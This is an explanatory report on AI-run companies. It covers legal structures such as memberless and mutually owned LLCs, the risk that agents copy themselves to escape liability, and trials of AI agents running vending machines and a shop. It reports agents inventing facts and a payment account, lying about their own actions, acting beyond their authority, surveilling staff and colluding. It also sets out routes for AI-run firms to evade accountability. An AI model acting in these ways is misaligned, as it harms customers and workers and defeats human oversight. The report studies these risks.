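# Self-Replicating AI-Run Companies: Risks, Responsibility and Oversight

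## What an AI-run company is and why its multiplication worries people

An AI-run company is a business in which AI agents make the decisions, with little or no human direction. The agents may set prices, choose suppliers, answer customers and pay the bills. A human may own the company and collect its profits, or there may be no human behind it. In 2026 the idea moved from law journals into politics when officials in Delaware and the government of Argentina put forward bills to charter such companies. The researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre warned that "M-corps" (machine corporations) could escape accountability by copying themselves, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They worry that these companies could multiply because software is easy to copy and companies are cheap to form.

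### The company as a legal person

In law, a legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are both legal persons. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, describes a corporation as an artificial entity that the state creates through a legal agreement and that prosecutors can charge with crimes. Legal persons have duties as well as rights, and Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, includes paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligence among those duties. He traces the modern form of this status to the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which could own goods and go to court as a single body.

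*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system is a legal person. Some groups campaign to change that, but AI-run companies are a separate issue, because an agent that runs a company acts through the company's legal status and needs none of its own. At least four US states prohibit personhood for AI, but Markovic points out that those bans would not apply to an ordinary company run by software.

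Two features of company law matter throughout this report. The first is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners normally lose only what they put into it. If a bakery poisons its customers, someone who invested $10,000 in it and takes no part in running it can lose the $10,000, but not their house. The rule exists to encourage investment. Owners can lose this protection through unusual misconduct, according to an explainer by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A court that makes owners pay a company's debts in this way "pierces the veil". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives fraud and injustice as the usual grounds.

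The other feature is that a company can own other companies. A subsidiary is a company that another company owns or controls, and two subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies. Limited liability applies at each level, so a parent that puts $10,000 into a subsidiary normally risks only that sum, and sister companies do not owe each other's debts. Businesses have honest reasons to use this structure, such as keeping a risky venture's debts from ruining a sound business. Brakel fears a less honest use, in which a firm sets up an AI entity, has it take risks the firm would not take itself, and lets it fail when things go wrong.

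### AI agents and their copies

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying, selling or signing. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A chatbot would reply with advice, whereas an agent would pick products, order stock, write the listings and keep adjusting until it reached the target or ran out of money. Hadfield and Koh also report that OpenAI divides the development of AI into five stages. The third stage is agents that act for a user over several days, and the fifth is systems that can work as whole organisations.

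Unlike a human manager, an agent consists of files: a model, a set of instructions, stored records of earlier work, and the passwords that let it act. Anyone with access to these can start a second agent with the same knowledge and aims, and pays only for the computing. A business that rents its model from a provider does not need the model file, because it can open another session and supply the same instructions and records. Brakel writes of thousands or millions of near-identical versions appearing overnight, all with much the same interests.

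Some writers see the digital nature of AI workers as the main commercial attraction of AI-run companies. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people focus too much on how clever a single model will be and overlook the advantages AI workers gain from being digital, though its author gives only a 25% chance that this picture is roughly right. The same property creates difficulties for lawyers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that AIs can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", and a court trying to identify which AI did something may find that it no longer exists.

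### Three arrangements

People use "AI company" to mean quite different things, and a sound argument against one may not apply to another.

The most common arrangement is a human-run firm that uses AI. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) mentions algorithmic trading firms such as XTX Markets and the adaptive systems that manage Amazon's supply chain. The software may make a great many decisions in a day, but the company is not AI-run, because directors and managers oversee the software, set its limits and can switch it off.

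Another kind of AI-run company is owned by humans but managed by AI. The startup Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it wanted to buy a small software or e-commerce business, for up to $1 million, and let its AI run much of it. According to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, the AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank. Skyfall would still own the business. Shareholders in large companies have left management to other people for centuries, but here the manager is an AI. The business still has an owner, either a human or a company with humans behind it, who takes the profits, can replace the manager and can be found by a court.

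A firm with no human owner or controller lacks even that. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) gave that name to legal entities without human controllers. It built on work by the law professor Shawn Bayern, who had argued in 2014 that existing company law already allows them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives a small example of how a firm might lose its owner. Software gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and collects the payments. If the record of who owns the software disappears, it keeps sending the newsletter and collecting payments, but nobody can say who owns the money.

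The term "AI-run company" covers both companies that AI manages for an owner and companies with no human behind them. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. An owner who never looks at the accounts is an owner in name only, and Byrnes's *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run* describes companies in which AIs make every decision and a human frontman signs the forms.

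### An invented example

Suppose Dana puts $20,000 into Larkfield, a company that sells phone chargers online, and lets an AI agent run it. The agent forms ten subsidiaries, gives each $1,000 and its own brand name, and starts a copy of itself to run each one. The sixth subsidiary buys a batch of chargers that overheat, and one sets fire to a family's kitchen, which costs $60,000 to repair. The family sues the subsidiary, wins, and finds that it has only $1,000 and some unsold stock. The other nine copies, which would probably have chosen the same supplier, keep trading, and the next day Larkfield's agent opens an eleventh subsidiary to take over the lost sales.

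A human fraudster could do much of this with paper companies, and a court that saw through the scheme might pierce the veil and make Larkfield or Dana pay. But a human has to find managers for ten businesses or run them all personally, and the copies remove that limit. A human fraudster can also go to prison, and Dana might too if she knew about the plan. If she did not know, it is much less clear what she did wrong. If Larkfield's owner has died or was never recorded, the family has no one left to sue.

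### The argument in steps

Hoel and Aguirre's warning belongs to a line of thought at least a decade old. Bayern observed that an algorithm in control of one company could form others and put further algorithms in control of those. In 2016 the blog post Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagined "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves". LoPucki added the part about punishment, and expected such entities to do best in crime, because there they would have the greatest advantage over firms with humans in charge. Put together, the argument runs:

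1. AI agents can run a firm, both in law and in practice.
2. Firms are cheap to form.
3. Software can copy itself, so a shortage of managers does not limit the number of firms.
4. Sanctions that work on people, prison above all, do not work on software.
5. Therefore a large number of companies could act, and do harm, with nobody answerable for them.

Later sections test each premise. They are not equally secure, and some hide more than one claim.

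Premise 1 holds only if there is a legal way for software to take control of a company and the software is good enough to keep it running. Either condition could fail while the other holds. Premise 2 involves anonymity as well as the filing fee. LoPucki complained in 2018 that American states competed to sell company charters, that most sold anonymous ones, and that governments therefore could not tell who controlled the entities they had created.

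The third premise is true of software, but each new company also needs registration, a bank account, some money and somebody to trade with. AI may also lead to a few giant firms rather than many small ones, for economic reasons. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents may not face the limits on growth that human firms do, such as slow communication and the need to supervise employees who would rather not work. Copies in one firm can also share whatever any of them learns. If Hadfield and Koh are right, the motive for splitting a business into a thousand companies would be mainly legal. Each company would have its own debts, as in Larkfield's case, and a regulator would have to pursue each one separately.

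The disagreement is sharpest on premise 4. *Law at the Speed of AI* says, "You cannot put an AI system in jail." Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI is like fining a person, or that the threat of being switched off deters an AI as prison deters people, and says that nobody knows. Arbel and colleagues think penalties can work on capable agents, whether or not those agents feel anything. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the prospect of losing them gives it a reason to obey the law. Their argument depends on the penalty reaching the right agent, and copying makes that agent hard to find.

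Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, because software that nobody can imprison may still have a human owner. According to Benedict, regulators usually assume that they can identify whoever made a decision, that they can compel that actor to comply, and that enforcement happens within a known jurisdiction. "Nobody answerable" can therefore mean that no responsible human exists, that one exists but is hidden, or that everyone knows who it is and no court can reach them. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a public register of owners helps when an owner is hidden, but not when there is no owner to list.

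### Who holds which position in 2026

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want jurisdictions to charter or allow only companies that have at least one identifiable person with real control over them. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which also published Brakel's essay against legal personhood for AI, so his view and Brakel's are not independent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has taken a similar position, as has Suleyman, who wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Public opinion seems to favor their position. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered US voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. However, the question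 was about AI systems, not companies that AI manages. Byrnes, who is deeply worried about AI, thinks that laws against AI-run companies would be trivial to get around, most obviously by using a frontman.

Others would rather charter such firms under conditions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and push the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court, whereas a company gives the law a defined target. A draft bill in the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the entity they describe. Both have a stake in the scheme, since one is the official who would run it and the other founded the firm building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, makes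 a similar case for his own bill. He told Harari that a legal category would make these companies easier to regulate, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", which AIs would run but identified humans would have to own. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes a narrower version that would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations.

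The doubters have less in common. O'Connell (2026), in *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, asks whether anyone would notice the difference. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, fears ruthless automated firms but holds that governments already have the tools to prevent the worst. Fagan expects ordinary property law to cope. Software would belong to its creator or, if nobody can trace the creator, to the first person to take control of it, with a bounty as encouragement if necessary. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies already have an off-switch, because a state can dissolve any company it has created. That is a strong reply for a single company, but in the Larkfield case the state would have to dissolve eleven companies before the agent could open another.

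## How an AI can control a company under existing law

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can do business only if someone arranges for its decisions to bind a company. In the easiest arrangement, a human owner approves whatever the AI decides. Shawn Bayern argues that American law also allows a company to have no owner and be run by software alone.

### The zero-member LLC

Bayern's method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. Its owners, called members, have limited liability and run the company under a private contract called the operating agreement. This contract can divide power in almost any way its authors choose, and they generally do not have to file it with the state.

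Some LLC statutes already allowed a company to go without members for a time. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) proposed using such a company to give software a lasting legal form. Five years later, Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
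2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the program needs and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company still exists, but it is governed only by its operating agreement, which gives legal force to the program's decisions. The program can own property, make contracts and go to court through the company. Bayern therefore calls its position "a very close surrogate for legal personhood", although the program itself is not a legal person.

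Suppose Dana had done this with Larkfield, the charger company in the earlier example. If the agent ordered chargers, Larkfield would owe the money, and an unpaid supplier could sue it. But no member could replace the agent or take the profits. Bayern points out that an LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs, so a court could still find Dana negligent for starting a dangerous system.

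Tying a company's acts to a program's output resembles existing business practice. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, observes that some business owners already receive payments that software calculates from complex formulas, and that the result binds them even if no human understands the details. He argues that courts could enforce a term such as "whatever the program decides" because they enforce much vaguer agreements, and the founder can make the terms as precise as necessary. He requires only that somebody can prove the program's output to a court. The program can be quite simple, such as a broker of cloud computing, but it needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one can lose by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer for this.

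The dispute is about the founder's withdrawal. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. By default, an LLC under that act dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. This grace period is useful when a company loses its last member unexpectedly. In one of Bayern's examples, a family keeps its assets in an LLC, the last parent dies, and the children have 30 days to decide whether to become members. Technical.ly mentions companies whose partners have all died, and adds that legislators probably weren't thinking of AI. Wyoming similarly gives the last member, or that person's legal representative, 90 days to name a replacement, according to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a law firm's guide.

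Bayern argues that a founder can remove the 90-day deadline. The model act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. The list includes some kinds of dissolution by a court but not the 90-day rule, so he concludes that an agreement can extend or delete it. New York's statute is more explicit, giving a company 180 days without members or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default limit and allows people to form an LLC before it has any members. Even if a deadline did apply, dissolution would only begin winding up, in which the company settles its debts and sells its assets. That can take years, and the company remains a legal person throughout.

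### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also offers a version in which neither company ever lacks a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the program in charge of its decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, which satisfies even a strict reading of the statutes but leaves no person as an owner of either. Corporation law generally stops a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, because managers could use those votes to keep themselves in power. Typical LLC statutes contain no such rule.

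Human members can also stay in place without having any power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, whom the founder picks largely at random and pays a small sum. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and the founder pays 20 to vote no every time. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the members can never overrule the program. Four supporters of the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. Many statutes let a court dissolve an LLC when its members are deadlocked, but only if a member asks, and courts rarely agree.

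### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argues that courts would not allow software to have sole control of an LLC. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies mainly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so on his reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also points to provisions that put members or managers in charge, and to the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager, as signs that legislators expected humans. His broader objection is that control by software alone is so absurd a result that judges would refuse to read the statutes as permitting it.

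Bayern answers that a definition does not override the working rules of a statute. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law expressly addresses companies with no members. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

Bayern also asks how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC, and they sue. Bayern doubts they would have a legal claim. If the court dissolved the company anyway, it would have to decide who gets the house, since the seller already has the money.

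The wording of the statutes strongly supports Bayern, at least in New York, but the charge of absurdity is harder to dismiss. A judge could accept that founders may lengthen the grace period and still refuse to let them make it endless, because the period is meant to allow time to find a new owner and nobody is looking for one. The house example also favors Bayern because nobody in it is harmed. In contrast, the family whose kitchen burned would have a claim, and the court would have a good reason to look for a human behind the company.

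Even if Scherer is right about companies without members, that may make little practical difference, because two LLCs that own each other do have members. LoPucki, who cited Scherer and called the memberless version questionable, thought the two-LLC arrangement would work. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that private parties could get the same result in practice.

No court appears to have ruled on a company of either kind. Bayern wrote in 2019 that some of the questions would have no answer until people tried the structures. He sounded more confident in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), where he said that his ideas "already work today" but conceded that everything in law is open to dispute.

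### Corporations and human directors

A corporation is harder for an AI to control than an LLC, because a board of directors normally manages it, and Delaware requires directors to be human. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* describes a general split in American law, in which corporations must have human managers but other kinds of firm may have any legal person as a manager. An AI still cannot be a manager in its own name, but a company it controls can manage one of these other firms. Bayern concluded from the rule on directors that an autonomous corporation was impossible.

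LoPucki disagreed and tested the point by forming a corporation without a board. Delaware's statute puts a board in charge unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. His certificate for BA 230 Corporation had an LLC manage it instead. The state accepted the filing and later listed the corporation as in good standing. This is weaker evidence than a court judgment, since nobody had challenged the arrangement, but it shows that the rule on human directors did not stop such a corporation from being formed. An AI that controlled the managing LLC would also have controlled the corporation.

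The requirement matters more for companies that sell shares to the public. LoPucki accepted that a company without a board might find no buyers for its shares. US securities rules also require anyone who owns more than 5% of a public company to disclose their identity and voting power. He concluded that an AI could hide its control of a public company only by committing securities fraud.

### Competition to sell charters

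LoPucki's main argument was that lawmakers would fail to stop these companies even if they wanted to. A founder can form a company in one place and trade in another, and the law of the first place still governs the company's internal affairs, such as who may own and manage it. American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. If Delaware required every company formed there to have a human in control, a founder could form the company elsewhere and still sell to customers in Delaware.

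Governments also earn money from charters, which according to LoPucki brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that adds restrictions risks losing this business to states that do not, so he expected the competition to end in no meaningful regulation. In his view, prevention would take four reforms: safety rules for the software, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of the humans behind them, and automated tracing of money across borders.

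He also examined company law in eight places outside the United States. All eight required a company to have a member or shareholder, but all allowed that owner to be another company. An LLC in the Cayman Islands needed no human manager. The United Kingdom required one human director, whom two corporate directors could outvote. In Germany, Japan and India, the owner had to appoint human representatives but could dismiss them at will. The required humans seemed to have real independence only in Switzerland and China. These findings date from 2018, and some of the laws may have changed since.

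Bayern agrees with much of this but is far less alarmed. He has written several times that a single permissive state would be enough. He has been less consistent about whether lawmakers could prevent autonomous companies. In one 2019 piece he wrote that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on if they had the will, and in the other that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent such companies. Both statements can be true, because a state can change its own law but not another state's.

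LoPucki's argument is limited, however, because the internal affairs doctrine covers only how a company governs itself. A state where Larkfield sells chargers can still make it pay for the fires they cause, even if it was chartered elsewhere. A state could also try to require every company that does business there to have a human controller, although LoPucki warns that constitutional protection for interstate commerce might help companies resist.

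### A human figurehead

Most people who want an AI to run their business have no reason to withdraw from it, because a founder who withdraws gives up the profits as well as the control. An owner who only wants to make money can stay on as the sole member and approve whatever the AI decides. Bayern suggested that some programmers might withdraw anyway for the technical challenge, or that customers might pay to set up a service that charges only what it costs to run. LoPucki added terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and the wish to avoid liability as possible motives.

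The owner does not have to approve each deal. *From Slaves to Synths?* explains that software can already make binding contracts on somebody's behalf under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws, and that the law treats the software's errors as those of the person or company that uses it.

LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, people who sit on a company's board for a fee and do as they are told. In a typical contract, an "authorized person" gives the instructions and the nominee agrees to resign on request. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's best interests, but LoPucki found that nominees commonly follow the person who appointed them instead. Two people were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Nobody could follow the affairs of that many firms, and a nominee who never asks where the instructions come from will not notice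 if an AI writes them.

Bayern argues that companies without owners are not much cause for worry, because an AI with one willing human can already do nearly everything such a company could. LoPucki replies that the human matters because almost anyone would refuse to do some things, friends and relatives can apply pressure, and the state can threaten prison. The human may also have second thoughts. A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement, dismiss the AI and keep the money, and Bayern himself calls the arrangement fragile for this reason. This helps regulators and victims because someone still has the legal power to stop the company, although the company's papers will not show whether that person ever uses it.

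### Statutes for organisations run through blockchain software

Before the 2026 bills in Delaware and Argentina, some legislatures had already written company law to accommodate decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that pools digital assets and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Vermont authorised a type of LLC that may run its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. In Wyoming, a DAO can be an LLC if its articles of organization state that it is a DAO, and in 2024 the state added a form for nonprofit associations, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). The Marshall Islands passed an act in 2022 that lets DAOs register as LLCs.

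These laws help AI-run companies mainly by making control through software look normal. Bayern cites Vermont's statute as evidence that courts would not find his construction absurd. But a law that lets software govern a company does not necessarily let the company have no owners. Dilendorf explains that Wyoming's ordinary LLC act applies to anything the DAO provisions don't cover.

The Brooklyn clinic has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold its own membership interest. LLC statutes typically define a member as a person, and an AI is not legally a person, so it would probably need a second company to hold the membership for it.

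An AI may be able to gain control more easily through voting. Some DAOs give votes to whoever holds their tokens (digital units recorded on the blockchain), and software can hold tokens. The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* argues that this already gives AI systems "legal personality by proxy", and asks what would happen if they came to hold most of the votes in a company. They could then direct the company even if no founder had planned to give them control.

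### State bans on AI personhood

Other states have legislated against AI personhood, and Markovic counted at least four with bans in 2026. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Idaho and Utah also have such laws, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines their rationale. These laws prevent an AI system from being a legal person in its own right. The Idaho and Utah laws also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects, which suggests that legislators were thinking about what deserves rights rather than who may manage a company.

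A company run by software can fall outside these bans on AI personhood, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. To reach such companies, a state would have to restrict who or what may control a company. It would then face Bayern's objection that no clear line separates an autonomous business from a nearly autonomous one, and it might also lose charter fees. A ban on AI personhood does not reduce a state's fees, because AI systems do not buy charters in their own names, so the spread of these bans is not evidence against LoPucki's view of charter competition.

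A judge in Idaho or Utah deciding whether an LLC can continue without members might still treat the state's ban as a sign that the legislature did not want AI systems to gain a person's powers by another route. That would strengthen Scherer's position in those states. The question would not arise if the company had kept one human member, even a passive one.

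## How well AI agents run businesses

An AI agent gains little from legal control of a company if it cannot keep the business going. Most of the public evidence on whether agents can do this comes from vending machines and one gift shop. Nearly all of it involves Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. By the end of 2025, the best agents could run a vending machine at a profit, with people filling the shelves and stepping in when something went wrong. The gift shop opened in April 2026 and was still losing money in September.

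### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some stackable baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

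The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers, agreed to stop when one of them pointed this out, and was offering discounts again within days. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

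On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain why this behavior started or how it stopped. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the errors. It also suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to agree to requests.

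Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a much better business. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

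Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. Shared blind spots are a problem for any plan to have one copy of an AI supervise another.

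Claudius was still easy to fool and often overlooked the law. It nearly agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. One employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. People stepped in each time. They also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything.

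Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agents. The agent running the newspaper's vending machine started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters talked it into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports the company's own judgment that the best models could run a vending machine profitably by the end of 2025.

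### Vending-Bench

Real vending machines are a slow way to compare models because each has different customers. Andon Labs therefore built Vending-Bench, a simulation that gives every model the same task. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published it in February 2025. According to Steel.dev, which tracks AI benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most early runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Technews reports that in one case Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that someone had hacked its bank account, and it tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

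The current version, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and runs a business for a simulated year, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent must deal with dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record until Opus 4.6 broke it in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July.

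| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | about $63,000 |

Opus 5 turned $500 into $11,182, but that was only about 18% of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make. Newer models have come out since July, so this may no longer be the best an agent can do.

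However, newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot things. It did better when set to reason less. Claude Fable 5, released in June, also scored below Opus 4.7.

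In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in the July 24 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 when it had no competitors, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attribute that sum to the Arena contest.

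### Andon Market

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, put an agent called Luna in charge, and gave it $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

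Luna, an AI store manager, chooses the stock, deals with suppliers and plans the shifts. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna also advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants, picked the staff and set their pay. Customers pay through Luna by picking up a telephone at the counter. Luna's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna took the problem to its human "Board".

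Humans do much of the rest. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is formally the workers' employer. Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted by Slashdot that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

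In August newspapers reported that an AI had fired a human for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI, Luna, had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The headlines therefore overstated Luna's role. According to Luna's post, most of its decisions need no human input, but an SFGate reporter who visited the shop wrote that humans had to rubber-stamp all of them. The amount of human input probably depends on the decision, with less needed for greeting cards than for dismissals.

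Luna has made odd and sometimes potentially unlawful mistakes. It ordered far too many candles and listed 1,000 toilet-seat covers for sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about its own actions, monitored its staff and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote the entry's text, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's account.

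The shop had lost $13,000 by late April, The Star reports. By September about $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and SFGate found that sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, even before rent and wages. A photograph accompanying KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (December 2026) shows $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet, a figure that could be the cash left or the sales so far. The tablet also shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2.

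It is hard to say how much of the loss is Luna's fault. New shops often lose money in their first months, rent in the area is high, and Andon Labs has no second shop with a human manager for comparison. SFist suspects publicity may have been the main aim. But the SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, in a place with plenty of passers-by, and thought the stock, which Luna had chosen, included nothing people wanted.

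### Other firms said to be run by AI

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent called Mona. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* credits Mona with making 44,000 kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales, closing business deals and hosting events. Mona accepted a loss on one event for exposure. According to technews, both the café and the San Francisco shop were losing money in September, which Andon Labs blamed on rent and staff costs.

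Skyfall AI's plan to buy a small online business is further from producing results. Gil reports that the startup first tested its AI on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a computer game about managing a theme park. Success in a game is weak evidence that an AI can deal with angry customers or unpaid invoices.

More trials may follow soon, because in September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its own shops. Pion lets other people hand their businesses over to an AI agent with email, a phone, banking and a web browser. Andon Labs hopes to learn from far more kinds of business than it could run itself. It concedes that large numbers of neglected AI-run businesses could cause more accidents, and argues for building strong automatic monitoring first.

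All these businesses have a human owner or a company behind them, so none is the kind of ownerless firm that Bayern and LoPucki described.

### Lying and price-fixing

The first version of Claudius failed partly because it was too generous. Later models have had the opposite problem in simulations where their instructions are to do whatever it takes to end the year with the most money.

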